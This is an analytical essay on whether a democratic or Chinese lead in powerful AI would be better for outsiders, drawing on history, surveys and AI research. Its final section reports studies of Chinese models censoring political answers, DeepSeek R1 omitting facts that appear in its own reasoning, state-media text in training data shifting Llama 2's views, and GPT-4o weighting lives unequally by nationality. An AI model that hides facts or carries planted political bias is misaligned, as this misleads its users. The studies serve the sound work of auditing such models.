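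Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for early work on digital currency, made the most serious objection, which is that an open society protects terrible moral ideas along with good ones. Dai's example was the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment, which Dai said was more common in the West than the ethical views that OscarD admires. Dai also found it very frightening that Western subcultures might break away with vast computing power and live by their own rules. Dai was torn, but leaned slightly towards a Chinese-led future despite the family's history with the Party.

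David Althaus replied with results from a survey of more than 1,000 people in several countries. About 16 to 19 per cent of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed extreme eternal punishment, compared with 10 to 14 per cent of Americans. Dai suspected that Chinese respondents had answered less carefully. Clare Harris, who analysed the data, said that random answers would rarely have met the survey's strict definition, and that the results held with or without the attention checks. Dai's example may therefore be wrong, but the broader objection still applies. Freedom gives people more chances to create something horrifying as well as to find a near-best future, so someone who cares mainly about avoiding the worst outcomes has less reason to want it.

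The argument about moral mistakes supports open societies and open debate, but not necessarily the dominance of one country. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), a later essay by MacAskill in the same series, recommends preventing autocracies from dominating the world. It also recommends preventing any single country from doing so, because a democracy could turn autocratic once it no longer needed its people as workers or soldiers. If someone has to lead, MacAskill thinks the better options include a coalition of democracies with power balanced among them.

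### Sharing wealth and protecting dissenters

Voters can remove a government that lets them starve. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Rights also protect people whom voters may not care about, such as unpopular minorities and critics of the government.

Votes could matter even more after powerful AI arrives. Today even a dictator needs workers, and so has some reason to keep them healthy and educated. If machines did all the work, that reason would disappear. OscarD worries that the state would then stop looking after people unless they kept political power.

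Joseph Chu, another commenter on OscarD's essay, thinks China might share the benefits of AI more widely than America would, because the Party is at least nominally communist. In America, the heads of AI companies could end up owning almost everything, and everyone else could live on whatever income those owners chose to hand out. Chu accepts that the Party might keep the benefits for itself.

Similar arguments appear in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a 2025 thread on the forum LessWrong ("USG" is the US government). One commenter expects China to share AI's wealth more fairly, because American workers have gained so little from decades of growth. Another replies that Xi has campaigned against inequality but also attacks "welfarism", and has preferred to revive the economy by backing strategic industries rather than giving consumers more to spend. The second commenter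 thinks Americans who lost their jobs to AI could vote for a radically different economic system within a few years. Being able to do so is an advantage, provided that elections still decide who holds power and happen before the new arrangements become permanent.

Data on present-day happiness are inconclusive. The commenter Arepo cited World Happiness Report figures in which China scores 5.92 for how people rate their lives, below Taiwan (6.67) but above Indonesia (5.62), which is a democracy. Chu cited a 2023 Ipsos survey that ranked China first, then gave it less weight after learning that it was conducted online and so missed many poorer people.

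Elections do much less for foreigners than for citizens. An American president who lets Americans go hungry will probably lose the next election, but one who neglects Indonesians may lose no votes. The argument from elections therefore gives Indonesians good reason to want democracy in Indonesia, but little reason to want America to have power over them.

### Exposing dangerous AI work

In the LessWrong thread, Erich Grunewald argues that secrecy and censorship would make the world less likely to hear about reckless decisions or early accidents in a Chinese AI project, citing the Communist Party's suppression of information about the origins of COVID. In America, journalists, courts, voters and non-profits can all put pressure on a lab or the government. Another commenter notes that employees have left OpenAI in protest over safety, and asks whether anyone has done the same at a Chinese lab.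 A sceptic replies that top labs publish little in any country.

*China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a June 2026 essay, agrees that America is better for whistleblowers. Someone at a Chinese lab who discovered a dangerous model would have to tell the Party privately, because going public would probably lead to punishment. Officials might ignore the warning for fear of looking like troublemakers.

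But the essay suggests that the Party may be more willing to act on a warning that reaches it. It watches for threats to its hold on power, and an AI system that escaped human control would be one. China also seems willing to put other goals ahead of speed. To build up its own chip industry, it was turning down Nvidia chips that America had allowed it to buy. It was also publicising court rulings that protected workers from replacement by AI. In America, polls showed widespread distrust of AI, yet no bill that might have made a real difference to safety had passed.

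These examples are weaker evidence than they look, because a government can protect jobs and chip factories and still be unable to recognise a dangerous model, or unwilling to stop one that might provide military power. A free press can expose a danger, but that is useful only if somebody then acts on it, which the press cannot guarantee.

Of the four reasons for democratic leadership, this one best supports having democracies build the most advanced AI themselves. It would be much weaker if a government took over the labs and classified their work, since reporters and judges would then find out much less. It also doesn't give the builders a right to rule other countries once the AI works.

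### Is democracy valuable in itself?

The defences of democracy so far have been instrumental, meaning that they rest on its results, such as better decisions or protection from repression. On an intrinsic defence, democracy is valuable even when it produces no better results. Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that people who disagree about justice can treat one another publicly as equals only if each has an equal say.

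This makes democratic dominance harder to justify. Indonesians would have no vote in the coalition that set terms for them. If political power must give an equal say to the people it governs, American power over Indonesia would fail that test however well Americans governed themselves. Chinese power would fail it too, but a world without a dominant country would do better on this measure than one dominated by either.

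In *Democratic Reason* (2013), Hélène Landemore defends democracy for its results. She argues that a large and diverse group can make better decisions than a small group of experts, because people who think differently notice different things. She also draws on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose voters choose between two options, and each has an independent 55 per cent chance of picking the right one. A majority of 101 voters will be right about 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9 per cent. But if each voter has only a 45 per cent chance, the larger group is almost certain to be wrong.

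Voters may be more often right than wrong on some questions but not on others. Americans know first-hand how American policies affect them, but know much less about how those policies affect Indonesians, and a policy that helps one group may hurt the other. Landemore's case for diversity would also be a reason to include Indonesians in the decision.

Jason Brennan is more pessimistic about voters. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he points out that a single vote almost never changes the result, so most people have little reason to learn about politics. Their mistakes also tend to run in the same direction, so they don't cancel out. He suggests trying "epistocracy", in which people who know more get more political power, for example through a test for voters. Whoever wrote the test could use it to exclude opponents, though the idea might appeal to people who doubt that the public understands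 superintelligence. Brennan also thinks democracies have generally done better than dictatorships, so his argument lends little support to the Chinese government.

In *The China Model* (2015), Daniel Bell defends a system closer to China's official ideal, with local elections and national leaders who rise through examinations and good performance in lower office. He thinks voters neglect people who cannot vote, including foreigners and future generations, and that well-chosen officials could take a longer view. This criticism matters more for AI dominance than for ordinary politics, because most of the people who would live under a dominant AI power are foreigners or not yet born.

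Bell's system has no reliable way to remove a leader who turns out to be bad. China abolished its presidential term limits in 2018, three years after his book appeared. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that the important question in politics is how people can remove bad rulers without bloodshed. If AI could make a ruler's position permanent, one bad choice might be impossible to undo. This is a strong reason to prefer democratic institutions to a well-run autocracy, and also a reason to avoid giving any leader decisive power over countries whose people cannot vote that leader out.

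### The view from neither country

Tomás B., who started the LessWrong thread, is a citizen of neither America nor China. Tomás assumes for the sake of argument that AGI will serve the national interest of whichever government has it, and asks why a foreigner should prefer the American government.

Several answers appeal to American ideals. One commenter notes that almost every country has emigrants in America who care about people back home, and fears that an AI serving Chinese nationalism would care only about the Han majority. An American, who admits to relying on a few conversations, says that "America First" is controversial among American intellectuals, while people in China are often puzzled that a country would have any other policy.

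Another commenter finds American values more attractive but also more dangerous for foreigners. A Chinese AI might decide that Confucian thought was good for China and leave everyone else alone, while an American AI might decide that democracy was right for everyone and feel obliged to deal with the Taliban. On this view, a government with values it considers universal is more likely to seek control of the whole world. But those values can also include respect for other people's right to govern themselves, so the danger depends largely on which value takes priority when they conflict.

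Some participants reject the comparison between national cultures. One cites a 2011 study by Christian Welzel in which most of the apparent gap between Asian and Western support for liberal values disappeared after accounting for education and access to knowledge. Others expect the people in charge to matter much more than the average citizen. A non-American commenter gives America a slight edge because of its people's values, but sees little hope for the rest of the world if powerful AI arrives under the current leaders of either country.

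*China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* describes how its writer, a citizen of an American ally, went from strongly preferring an American victory to being much more ambivalent. OscarD remains fairly confident that an American-led future would be better, but is quite uncertain by how much. This matters because a small advantage would justify only a little extra danger. Arepo argues that the Chinese government could be worse for people's welfare than most democracies, but that stoking international tension to stop it from winning could still do more harm than good.

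Grunewald also doubts that people often get to choose between American and Chinese AGI, and thinks a more realistic choice is whether China gets AGI 6 to 12 months after America or 3 to 6 months after. For Tomás B., the value of those extra months would depend on what America did with them and how it treated people who couldn't vote there.

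## How have democracies used power over outsiders?

Democracies have mostly treated outsiders better than autocracies have, but much worse than they treat their own citizens. They rarely fight one another, and the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly after 1945 to conquer anyone. But democracies also ran colonial empires, secretly overthrew foreign governments and invaded Iraq over weapons it did not have.

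### Peace between democracies

Democracies rarely go to war with each other, a pattern political scientists call the democratic peace. They usually study it by comparing pairs of countries, year by year, to see which pairs fight. Pairs of democracies fight much less than other pairs, but democracy may not be the reason, because many democracies are also rich, trade with one another and were on the same side in the Cold War.

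*Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (2021) calculates that a hidden cause would have to be 47 times more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs to explain the whole link between democracy and peace. By this measure, the link is at least five times as robust as the one between smoking and lung cancer. No alternative cause that scholars have suggested so far is close to strong enough to explain it.

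*Triangulating War* (2018) argues instead that shared enemies explain the peace between democracies. Two countries that face the same enemy have good reason not to weaken each other. Once the paper's statistical model includes shared enemies and the wider network of conflicts, two democracies without a common enemy, an alliance or other reasons for restraint are more likely to clash than a democracy and an autocracy. The paper also counts 177 fatal disputes between democracies from 1816 to 2001, though most such disputes fall far short of war.

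A result that reverses when the model changes is not enough to overturn decades of research. But if shared enemies explain even part of the peace among democracies, a coalition that used decisive AI superiority to overpower its rivals would also remove one of its members' reasons to get along.

Experiments suggest that voters care whether a country is a democracy when deciding whether to support attacking it. The political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked Americans and Britons about an imaginary country that was developing nuclear weapons. Support for an attack was more than ten percentage points lower when the researchers described the country as a democracy. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* reports the same kind of effect in Brazil and Germany, with about 3,000 respondents in each.

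The democratic peace offers little reassurance to people who live under autocracies, such as citizens of China or Iran. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay that strongly favours liberal democracy, admits there is only weak evidence that democracies fight less overall. It is also unclear whether they fight autocracies less often than autocracies fight one another.

### Famine and mass killing

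Amartya Sen found that democracies with a free press do not have major famines, a finding about people who can vote. In 1943, up to three million people died in a famine in Bengal, a province of British India whose people were ruled by Britain but had no vote in its democracy. Bengal had its own elected ministers, but London controlled wartime shipping, and Winston Churchill's government turned down repeated requests to send more grain. Historians still disagree about how many lives those shipments could have saved.

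A free press did help. In August 1943 The Statesman, a British-owned newspaper in Calcutta, published photographs of the dying, and the outcry put pressure on officials to organise relief. Sen, who saw the famine as a child, later cited the paper's role. But the photographs appeared months after people began to starve, and British politicians did not depend on Bengali votes. India stayed very poor for decades after independence in 1947, yet it never had another famine on that scale.

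The figures on mass killing are more favourable to democracies. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* sorts deaths from mass violence since 1800 by the type of regime involved. Totalitarian governments, which try to control almost all of private life, account for 153 million deaths, or 60 per cent. Other authoritarian governments account for 76 million, or 30 per cent, and democracies for less than 3 per cent.

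These figures count both citizens and foreigners, and many victims of Stalin and Mao were their own citizens. They leave out accidental famines, so British failures in Bengal would not count. Democracies also governed only a small share of the world for much of the period. The essay's writers say they are not historians and are unsure about many of the classifications. Correcting for all of this might narrow the gap considerably, but it would probably still be large.

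### The nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. This is the closest a democracy has come to the kind of power that decisive AI superiority might bring. The United States began this period by destroying Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In August 1945, 85 per cent of Americans approved of the bombings, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017).

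After Japan surrendered, President Truman did not use the atomic bomb again or try to force the Soviet army out of Eastern Europe with it. When Stalin cut off the roads and railways to West Berlin in 1948, Truman sent food and coal by air. He also sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs.

The United States even offered to give up its monopoly on nuclear weapons. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, Truman's representative at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, from mining uranium to producing bomb materials. Its inspectors would look for secret programmes, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and destroy the ones it had.

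The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto, and the Baruch Plan failed within months. The plan deserves some credit, because few governments have offered to give up such an advantage. But it required Stalin to open his country to inspectors while America still had the bomb, and to trust that America would later disarm. Dean Acheson, who had led work on an earlier version, thought Baruch's demand about the veto would make agreement harder. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal has a similar problem, because a rival must accept the winner's terms and then hope the winner keeps its promises.

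Some people wanted a much more aggressive policy. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy the ability of any country that was not an ally to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. Truman rejected preventive war. In 1950, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended, his advisers opposed it in a policy paper, partly because they thought many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

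But a preventive war might also have failed. The United States had about 9 bombs in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948. Those 50 were unassembled, and it took 39 men more than two days to put one together. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities could kill 2.7 million people. The committee did not expect the attacks to make the Soviet government surrender or to stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

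Truman's restraint is therefore only partial evidence of good values. He had both moral and practical reasons not to attack, and nobody can say which he would have followed if they had conflicted. A coalition with decisive AI superiority could face that conflict, because if it could disarm China quickly and at little risk to itself, only its values would stop it.

### Colonial rule by elected governments

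During the same four years, another democracy, the Netherlands, was fighting to keep its empire. All Dutch adults had been able to vote since 1919. Indonesia declared independence in August 1945, two days after Japan announced its surrender. The Netherlands had itself just been freed from Nazi occupation, but it sent more than 100,000 soldiers to take its colony back. About 100,000 Indonesians died in the war that followed.

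The Netherlands had a parliament, independent courts and newspapers throughout Indonesia's war of independence (1945–1949). In 2022, after a large study funded by the Dutch government, historians concluded that Dutch forces had used extreme violence on a wide scale during the war and that politicians and judges had tolerated it. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, apologised that year, after most of the victims had died.

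Indonesian resistance and American pressure ended the war, rather than Dutch voters. The resistance made the war expensive, and the United States threatened to cut off aid that the Netherlands needed to rebuild. The Dutch recognised Indonesia's independence in December 1949. This supports MacAskill's preference for a coalition in which power is balanced, because democracies can sometimes restrain one another. But America had this influence because the Dutch needed its money. If one country supplied nearly all the coalition's AI, no other member could put the same pressure on it.

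British rule in Kenya shows that scrutiny can curb abuses, though elections may add little to it. During a rebellion in the 1950s, the colonial government held tens of thousands of people in camps, where many were tortured. In March 1959 guards at a camp called Hola beat 11 prisoners to death. Officials first blamed the deaths on drinking water. After the truth came out, members of Parliament from both main parties condemned the killings, and the government soon wound down the camps. Yet in October British voters gave the same government a larger majority.

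Parliament and the press stopped a serious abuse after several years. But voters were concerned with other issues, and the people in the camps could not vote against the government that had put them there.

### Covert regime change

Democratic governments have also acted against foreigners without telling their own voters. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counts 64 secret and 6 open American attempts to change foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. The secret ones include coups, help for armed rebels and money for political parties. About 39 per cent of the secret attempts brought to power the government that Washington wanted.

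The United States backed authoritarian forces in 44 of the 64 cases. At least six of the attempts aimed to replace a liberal democracy with an authoritarian government. O'Rourke thinks American leaders acted mainly for security, fearing that a country might join the Soviet side. They often preferred a friendly dictator to an unfriendly democrat. The democratic peace finding leaves out much of this, since secretly helping to bring down an elected government does not count as a war.

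The CIA armed rebels in Indonesia in 1958, but the rebellion failed. In 1965 and 1966 the Indonesian army and its allies killed between 500,000 and 1 million people whom they accused of being communists. American officials encouraged the army and gave it intelligence.

In the forum discussion of *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a Chinese-Indonesian doctoral student in sociology cites these killings as proof that a country can commit violence in the name of freedom. A contributor to the essay agrees that America bears substantial responsibility, but blames fanatical anti-communism and argues that officials hid such operations from Congress and the public because the operations violated the country's principles. A democracy can later open its files, admit what it did and change course, whereas the Chinese Communist Party still prints Mao's face on its banknotes.

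Another commenter warns against excusing liberal governments too easily by saying they betrayed their principles, since communists can say the same of Stalin. The defence is still stronger for liberalism, because a free press and independent courts make crimes more likely to be discovered, and Lenin's system deliberately removed both.

Yet the United States did not release the files of its embassy in Jakarta until 2017, half a century after the killings. Correction this late can prevent a later crime, but it cannot undo permanent harm. AI could also make secrets easier to keep. A covert operation in 1965 needed many people, any of whom might talk to a journalist, while one run mostly by AI systems might need only a few.

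### When democracies had the upper hand

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, no country could match the power of the United States and its allies. Many good things followed. Much of Eastern Europe became democratic and chose to join the European Union. In 2003 the United States began PEPFAR, a programme to fight HIV among people abroad who could not vote in American elections. Its administrators estimate that it has saved about 25 million lives, mostly in Africa.

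That president was George W. Bush, who also invaded Iraq that year. Bush argued that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones, but inspectors later found no stockpiles. The group Iraq Body Count has recorded around 200,000 violent civilian deaths since the invasion, many caused by insurgents and militias that emerged in the chaos.

The institutions that were supposed to catch such mistakes did not do so in time. Congress voted for the war by a wide margin, most large American newspapers did not question the claims about weapons enough, and voters re-elected Bush in 2004. Journalists did expose the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib that year. The United States also let Iraqis choose their own government. When the two countries could not agree on terms for American troops to stay, it withdrew them in 2011, which an autocratic conqueror might not have done.

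Democracies have also failed outsiders by withholding help. In 1994 extremists in Rwanda murdered at least half a million people, mostly from the Tutsi minority, while the countries with the power to intervene evacuated their own citizens. In 2025 the Trump administration closed the agency that had delivered much of PEPFAR's help. The foreigners kept alive by the programme could defend it only by persuading Americans to care.

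The dominance of democracies did not produce a lasting spread of freedom either. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that democracy scores rose through the 1990s but have declined since about 2004. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, recorded a nineteenth consecutive year of global decline in 2024. Some of the decline happened inside democracies, such as India and Hungary. Yet liberal democracies account for about three quarters of the world's economic output.

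Amodei might answer that this lead was never decisive, that China was catching up, and that with enough power the coalition could protect new democracies and isolate dictators. But a lack of power does not explain Hungary's democratic decline, since Hungary belongs to both the European Union and NATO. The coalition would also need the will to defend freedom, which depends on its own politics.

Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* argues that Amodei is asking the wrong question, because what matters to outsiders is whether a country is aggressive. The article considers America far more aggressive than China, citing Vietnam, the wars after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the seizure of Venezuela's president and threats to take Greenland by force. The threats against Greenland are also awkward for democratic peace theory, since Greenland belongs to Denmark, a democracy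 and an American ally.

The article is right that repression at home is different from aggression abroad. Its comparison is less fair to the United States than it seems, because China has never had America's ability to act almost anywhere. Still, Amodei's case depends on democracies using great power well, and most of the article's examples show a democracy using it badly.

### What citizens say they would accept

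Surveys can help show what voters would allow, though people may answer differently in a real crisis. In July 2015, Sagan and Valentino gave a representative sample of Americans a made-up news story (*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, 2017). In the story, the United States imposes sanctions on Iran, Iran attacks an American warship, and Congress declares war. The president can either march on Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or drop an atomic bomb on an Iranian city to try to end the war.

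About 60 per cent of respondents approved of a nuclear strike on Iran that would kill 100,000 civilians. The Harvard Crimson (2017) reports that almost 60 per cent still approved when it would kill two million. Those who approved of the deadlier strike were accepting 100 Iranian deaths for each American life saved. An even larger share of respondents approved of conventional bombing that would kill 100,000 civilians and was meant to frighten Iran into surrendering. Sagan described public support for protecting civilians as "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war".

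Support for the bomb was strongly linked to a belief in retribution. A large majority of those who favoured it said the Iranian people were partly to blame because they had not overthrown their government. This is alarming because, if AI makes dictators impossible to overthrow, voters elsewhere could still blame the people living under them for failing to do so.

The story leaves out things that might change people's minds in a real war, such as generals or allies arguing against the strike. When Sagan and Valentino added an equally effective diplomatic settlement, fewer people wanted to use the bomb. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery later repeated part of the experiment and found less support for the strike when they asked people about the ethics and law of killing civilians first. In *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, a later debate, Sagan and Valentino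 call for more research on what might weaken these instincts.

American behaviour has also been better than the survey might suggest. Valentino notes in *Moral Character or Character of War?* (2016) that the United States has not deliberately targeted civilians on a large scale since Vietnam. Valentino thinks changing moral views are only part of the reason. Another may be that no enemy since then has been likely to kill 20,000 American soldiers.

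People in some other democracies hold similar views. Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran similar surveys in the United States, Britain, France and Israel for *Kettles of Hawks*. In each country, a majority or nearly a majority would support using nuclear weapons if they worked better than conventional ones. Support fell as civilian deaths rose, unlike in the Iran experiment. People who cared more about their compatriots than about foreign civilians, or who believed more strongly in retribution, were more willing to use the weapons.

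American voters, however, don't seem eager to use military force to increase their country's power. YouGov's *Survey* (2026) asked 1,133 American adults in early March, just after the war with Iran began, which goals justify military intervention abroad. Only 20 per cent said increasing American power always or usually does, and 47 per cent said it rarely or never does. Support for promoting democracy was only slightly higher, with 24 per cent saying it always or usually justifies intervention, compared with 47 per cent for preventing terrorism. Public opinion might therefore discourage a war of conquest, but it would also give a president little reason to take risks for the freedom of foreigners.

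Most of these surveys covered only democracies, so they do not show whether people in autocracies care more or less about outsiders. The survey on eternal punishment that David Althaus cited in the debate about OscarD's essay allows a comparison. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes it in full. Althaus and colleagues questioned 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and kept the answers of 1,084.

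To count as consistent supporters, respondents had to agree that people should create a hell, if none existed, to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. They also had to choose "forever" when asked how long the worst people should suffer unbearable pain, and say that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved this. Between 11 and 14 per cent qualified in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, compared with 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

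The data have serious problems. The researchers mainly used one recruitment website for the American and British respondents and a different one for the other four countries, so differences between the sites' users could explain some of the gap. The samples were not representative of each country's population. For example, 39 per cent of the Americans from the first site were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14 per cent of a smaller group of Americans from the second. Only 13 per cent of the Pakistani respondents passed the checks for attention, honesty and consistency. Translation may have changed the meaning of some questions, and people who are paid per survey often hurry.

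A stricter sample of 748 people gave similar results, with slightly less support for punishment. Western publics do modestly better in this comparison, but it is about punishing evil people, not foreigners. Roughly one American respondent in eight still consistently endorsed torturing people forever.

### Compared with autocracies

Supporters of a democratic lead can reply that every great power has mistreated outsiders, and that democracies should be compared with autocracies that had similar power. One such comparison is in Indonesia, which Japan, under a military-dominated government, occupied from 1942 to 1945. A United Nations report later estimated that about four million people died there from hunger and forced labour. The estimate is rough, but even a much lower figure would far exceed the death toll of the Dutch war.

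Germany and Japan after 1945 are an even better comparison, because the winners had almost complete power over the losers. People had good reason to prefer American occupation to Soviet occupation. The Americans, British and French let West Germans elect their own parliament in 1949, and Japan regained its independence in 1952. The Soviet Union imposed one-party rule on East Germany and most of Eastern Europe, then sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 when their people or governments tried to change course.

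This reply works well only if some country is certain to dominate. Indonesians could reasonably prefer Dutch rule to Japanese rule, but they wanted, and fought for, independence from both.

A coalition with decisive AI superiority would also lack many of the restraints that made past democracies behave better. Resistance made the Dutch war too costly, and American deaths helped turn voters against the war in Vietnam. A coalition that fought with robots could wage a similar war without losing any soldiers. After the Second World War, the United States rebuilt West Germany and Japan partly because it wanted strong allies against the Soviet Union. A coalition that had already overpowered every rival would not need allies, so it would need some other reason to be generous.

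## Do AI systems take on the values of the country that builds them?

AI systems partly take on the values of the country that builds them. Chinese models tend to follow their government's position on politics, most likely because Chinese law requires it. On wider moral questions, Chinese and American models give similar answers, which are closer to those of Americans than to those of Chinese people. In the United States, companies write the guidelines that shape a model's values, and voters have not approved them.

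In a 2024 article, Altman assumes that the leading country's politics will spread along with its AI. Anthropic similarly argues that the political systems in which companies build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for developing and using it. If Altman and Anthropic are right, people in Indonesia have reason to care which country leads even if neither superpower ever threatens them, because they may get news, schooling and medical advice from the leader's models.

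### Where values enter

A political system could influence a model at five stages. Laws can govern what models may tell people. Companies turn those laws, along with their own views, into guidelines. In the main stage of training, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and picks up attitudes from that text. Developers then use fine-tuning, a shorter round of training, to make the model follow the guidelines. When a company deploys the model, it can add a system prompt (standing instructions that users don't normally see) or filters that block certain questions.

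Through its laws, the Chinese government strongly influences company policy, fine-tuning and deployment. The American government has less direct influence over models' answers, although officials can pressure companies. Neither government controls all the training text, because developers in both countries collect much of it from the same internet.

### What Chinese law changes

China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, describes the test that a company must pass before it launches a public service. The company submits 2,000 questions, and its model must handle at least 90 per cent of them acceptably, either by refusing or by answering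 within approved limits. The model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of the harmless questions.

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek's 36 per cent and Baidu's 32 per cent. The American models refused less than 3 per cent of the time. Some answers were also false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

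The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger. Slanted training text is therefore probably not the main cause, since the language of the question should then matter most. Weaker technology cannot explain the gap between Chinese and American models either, because it shrank on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the rules took effect, refused just 10 per cent of the time. Pan and Xu warn that their data cannot prove that the rules caused the refusals, but the rules fit the evidence better than any other explanation they considered.

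*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested DeepSeek's R1 model on 646 sensitive topics, helps to show where the censorship happens. Sometimes the service returned only an error message, which suggests a filter at deployment. In other cases, the model's written reasoning contained sensitive facts that its final answer omitted or reworded. The model had evidently learned those facts in training, and fine-tuning had probably taught it to leave them out.

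The rules also seem to affect answers about other countries. In April 2026, CEIAS asked four newer Chinese models the same 40 questions about 37 places. On politically sensitive topics, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 switched to Chinese government messaging in about a third of its answers, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in about a quarter. When asked how Australia viewed the international order, Kimi soon moved on to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. The models didn't do this on questions about food and geography, except when the questions were about Taiwan.

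On the ten most affected topics, this messaging appeared in 24 per cent of the four models' answers in English and 59 per cent in Mandarin. For Alibaba's Qwen, however, the figure was about 14 per cent in both languages, so companies under the same law can produce quite different models. The test has weaknesses: an American model, Claude, scored the answers, and CEIAS asked each question only once, through an outside service whose providers may have added their own instructions.

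CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found a smaller effect in an earlier Kimi model. The model agreed with about 26 per cent of Party talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Neither test used Indonesian, so it is uncertain how much of this an Indonesian user would notice.

### Training text crosses borders

Governments can also influence models that foreign companies build. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a public collection of training text for news that the Chinese state had written or selected. They found 3.1 million Chinese-language documents that shared long passages with this news. These made up 1.64 per cent of the collection's Chinese-language documents, but were about 41 times as numerous as those from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned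 particular political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 per cent.

The researchers then gave extra training to Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. After it was trained on 6,400 articles scripted by the Chinese state, almost 80 per cent of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model said yes, while a version trained on 64,000 such articles said China was a democracy.

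Commercial American models show signs of the same influence. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without language labels. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75 per cent of the time. Across 37 countries whose languages are spoken mainly within their borders, models from OpenAI and Anthropic tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language when the country's press was less free. Repeat tests on newer models showed the same pattern.

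Outsiders don't know exactly what text these companies use, so the link to state media is partly an inference. But the experiments support one another, and they cast some doubt on Anthropic's claim, since companies in a democracy built these models. State media are easy to collect because they rarely charge readers, while many independent newspapers do. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) gathers 118 million state media articles into one dataset. An American lead would not stop other governments from putting large amounts of text online that American companies then use.

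### Do models share a country's wider values?

Political differences between models are fairly clear. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then to rate how positive their own descriptions were. Chinese models answering in Chinese described Chinese, Russian and North Korean leaders more positively, while American models answering in English were more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists.

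Moral differences between Chinese and American models are much smaller. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), Haslett, Huang and colleagues gave two questionnaires to ten models from each country and compared their answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. Both groups of models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, made only a slight difference.

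These two results are compatible. The questionnaires covered topics such as loyalty, divorce and euthanasia, and Haslett and colleagues did not use survey questions about political systems, for which they had no Chinese answers. The Chinese government seems to have changed what models say about the subjects it cares about, and let the training text shape much of the rest.

Models from autocracies also don't seem more authoritarian in general. In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) tested 17 models from China, Russia, Europe and the United States for three attitudes: submission to authority, support for harming people when authorities approve, and strong attachment to traditional norms. They used 15 questionnaires designed for people, 120 invented situations and 1,000 realistic writing requests, all in English. Of the three models that stood out as most authoritarian, one was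 American (xAI's Grok), one European and one Russian.

All 17 models agreed with a substantial share of the authoritarian statements in the questionnaires, but they expressed such views much less often in realistic tasks. The questionnaire results look worse than they are because the models are being compared with an imaginary person who rejects every authoritarian statement. *The Ethics Engine* (2025) reports that GPT-4, Claude and Grok scored about half as high as typical people on one such questionnaire.

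A model may have some values that nobody in its home country chose. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in different countries. For each country, they fitted a logarithmic curve relating the number of lives to the value the model placed on them, then calculated how many lives in one country the model treated as equal to one in another. OpenAI's GPT-4o treated about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. It also valued Pakistani lives above Chinese lives, and Chinese lives above American lives.

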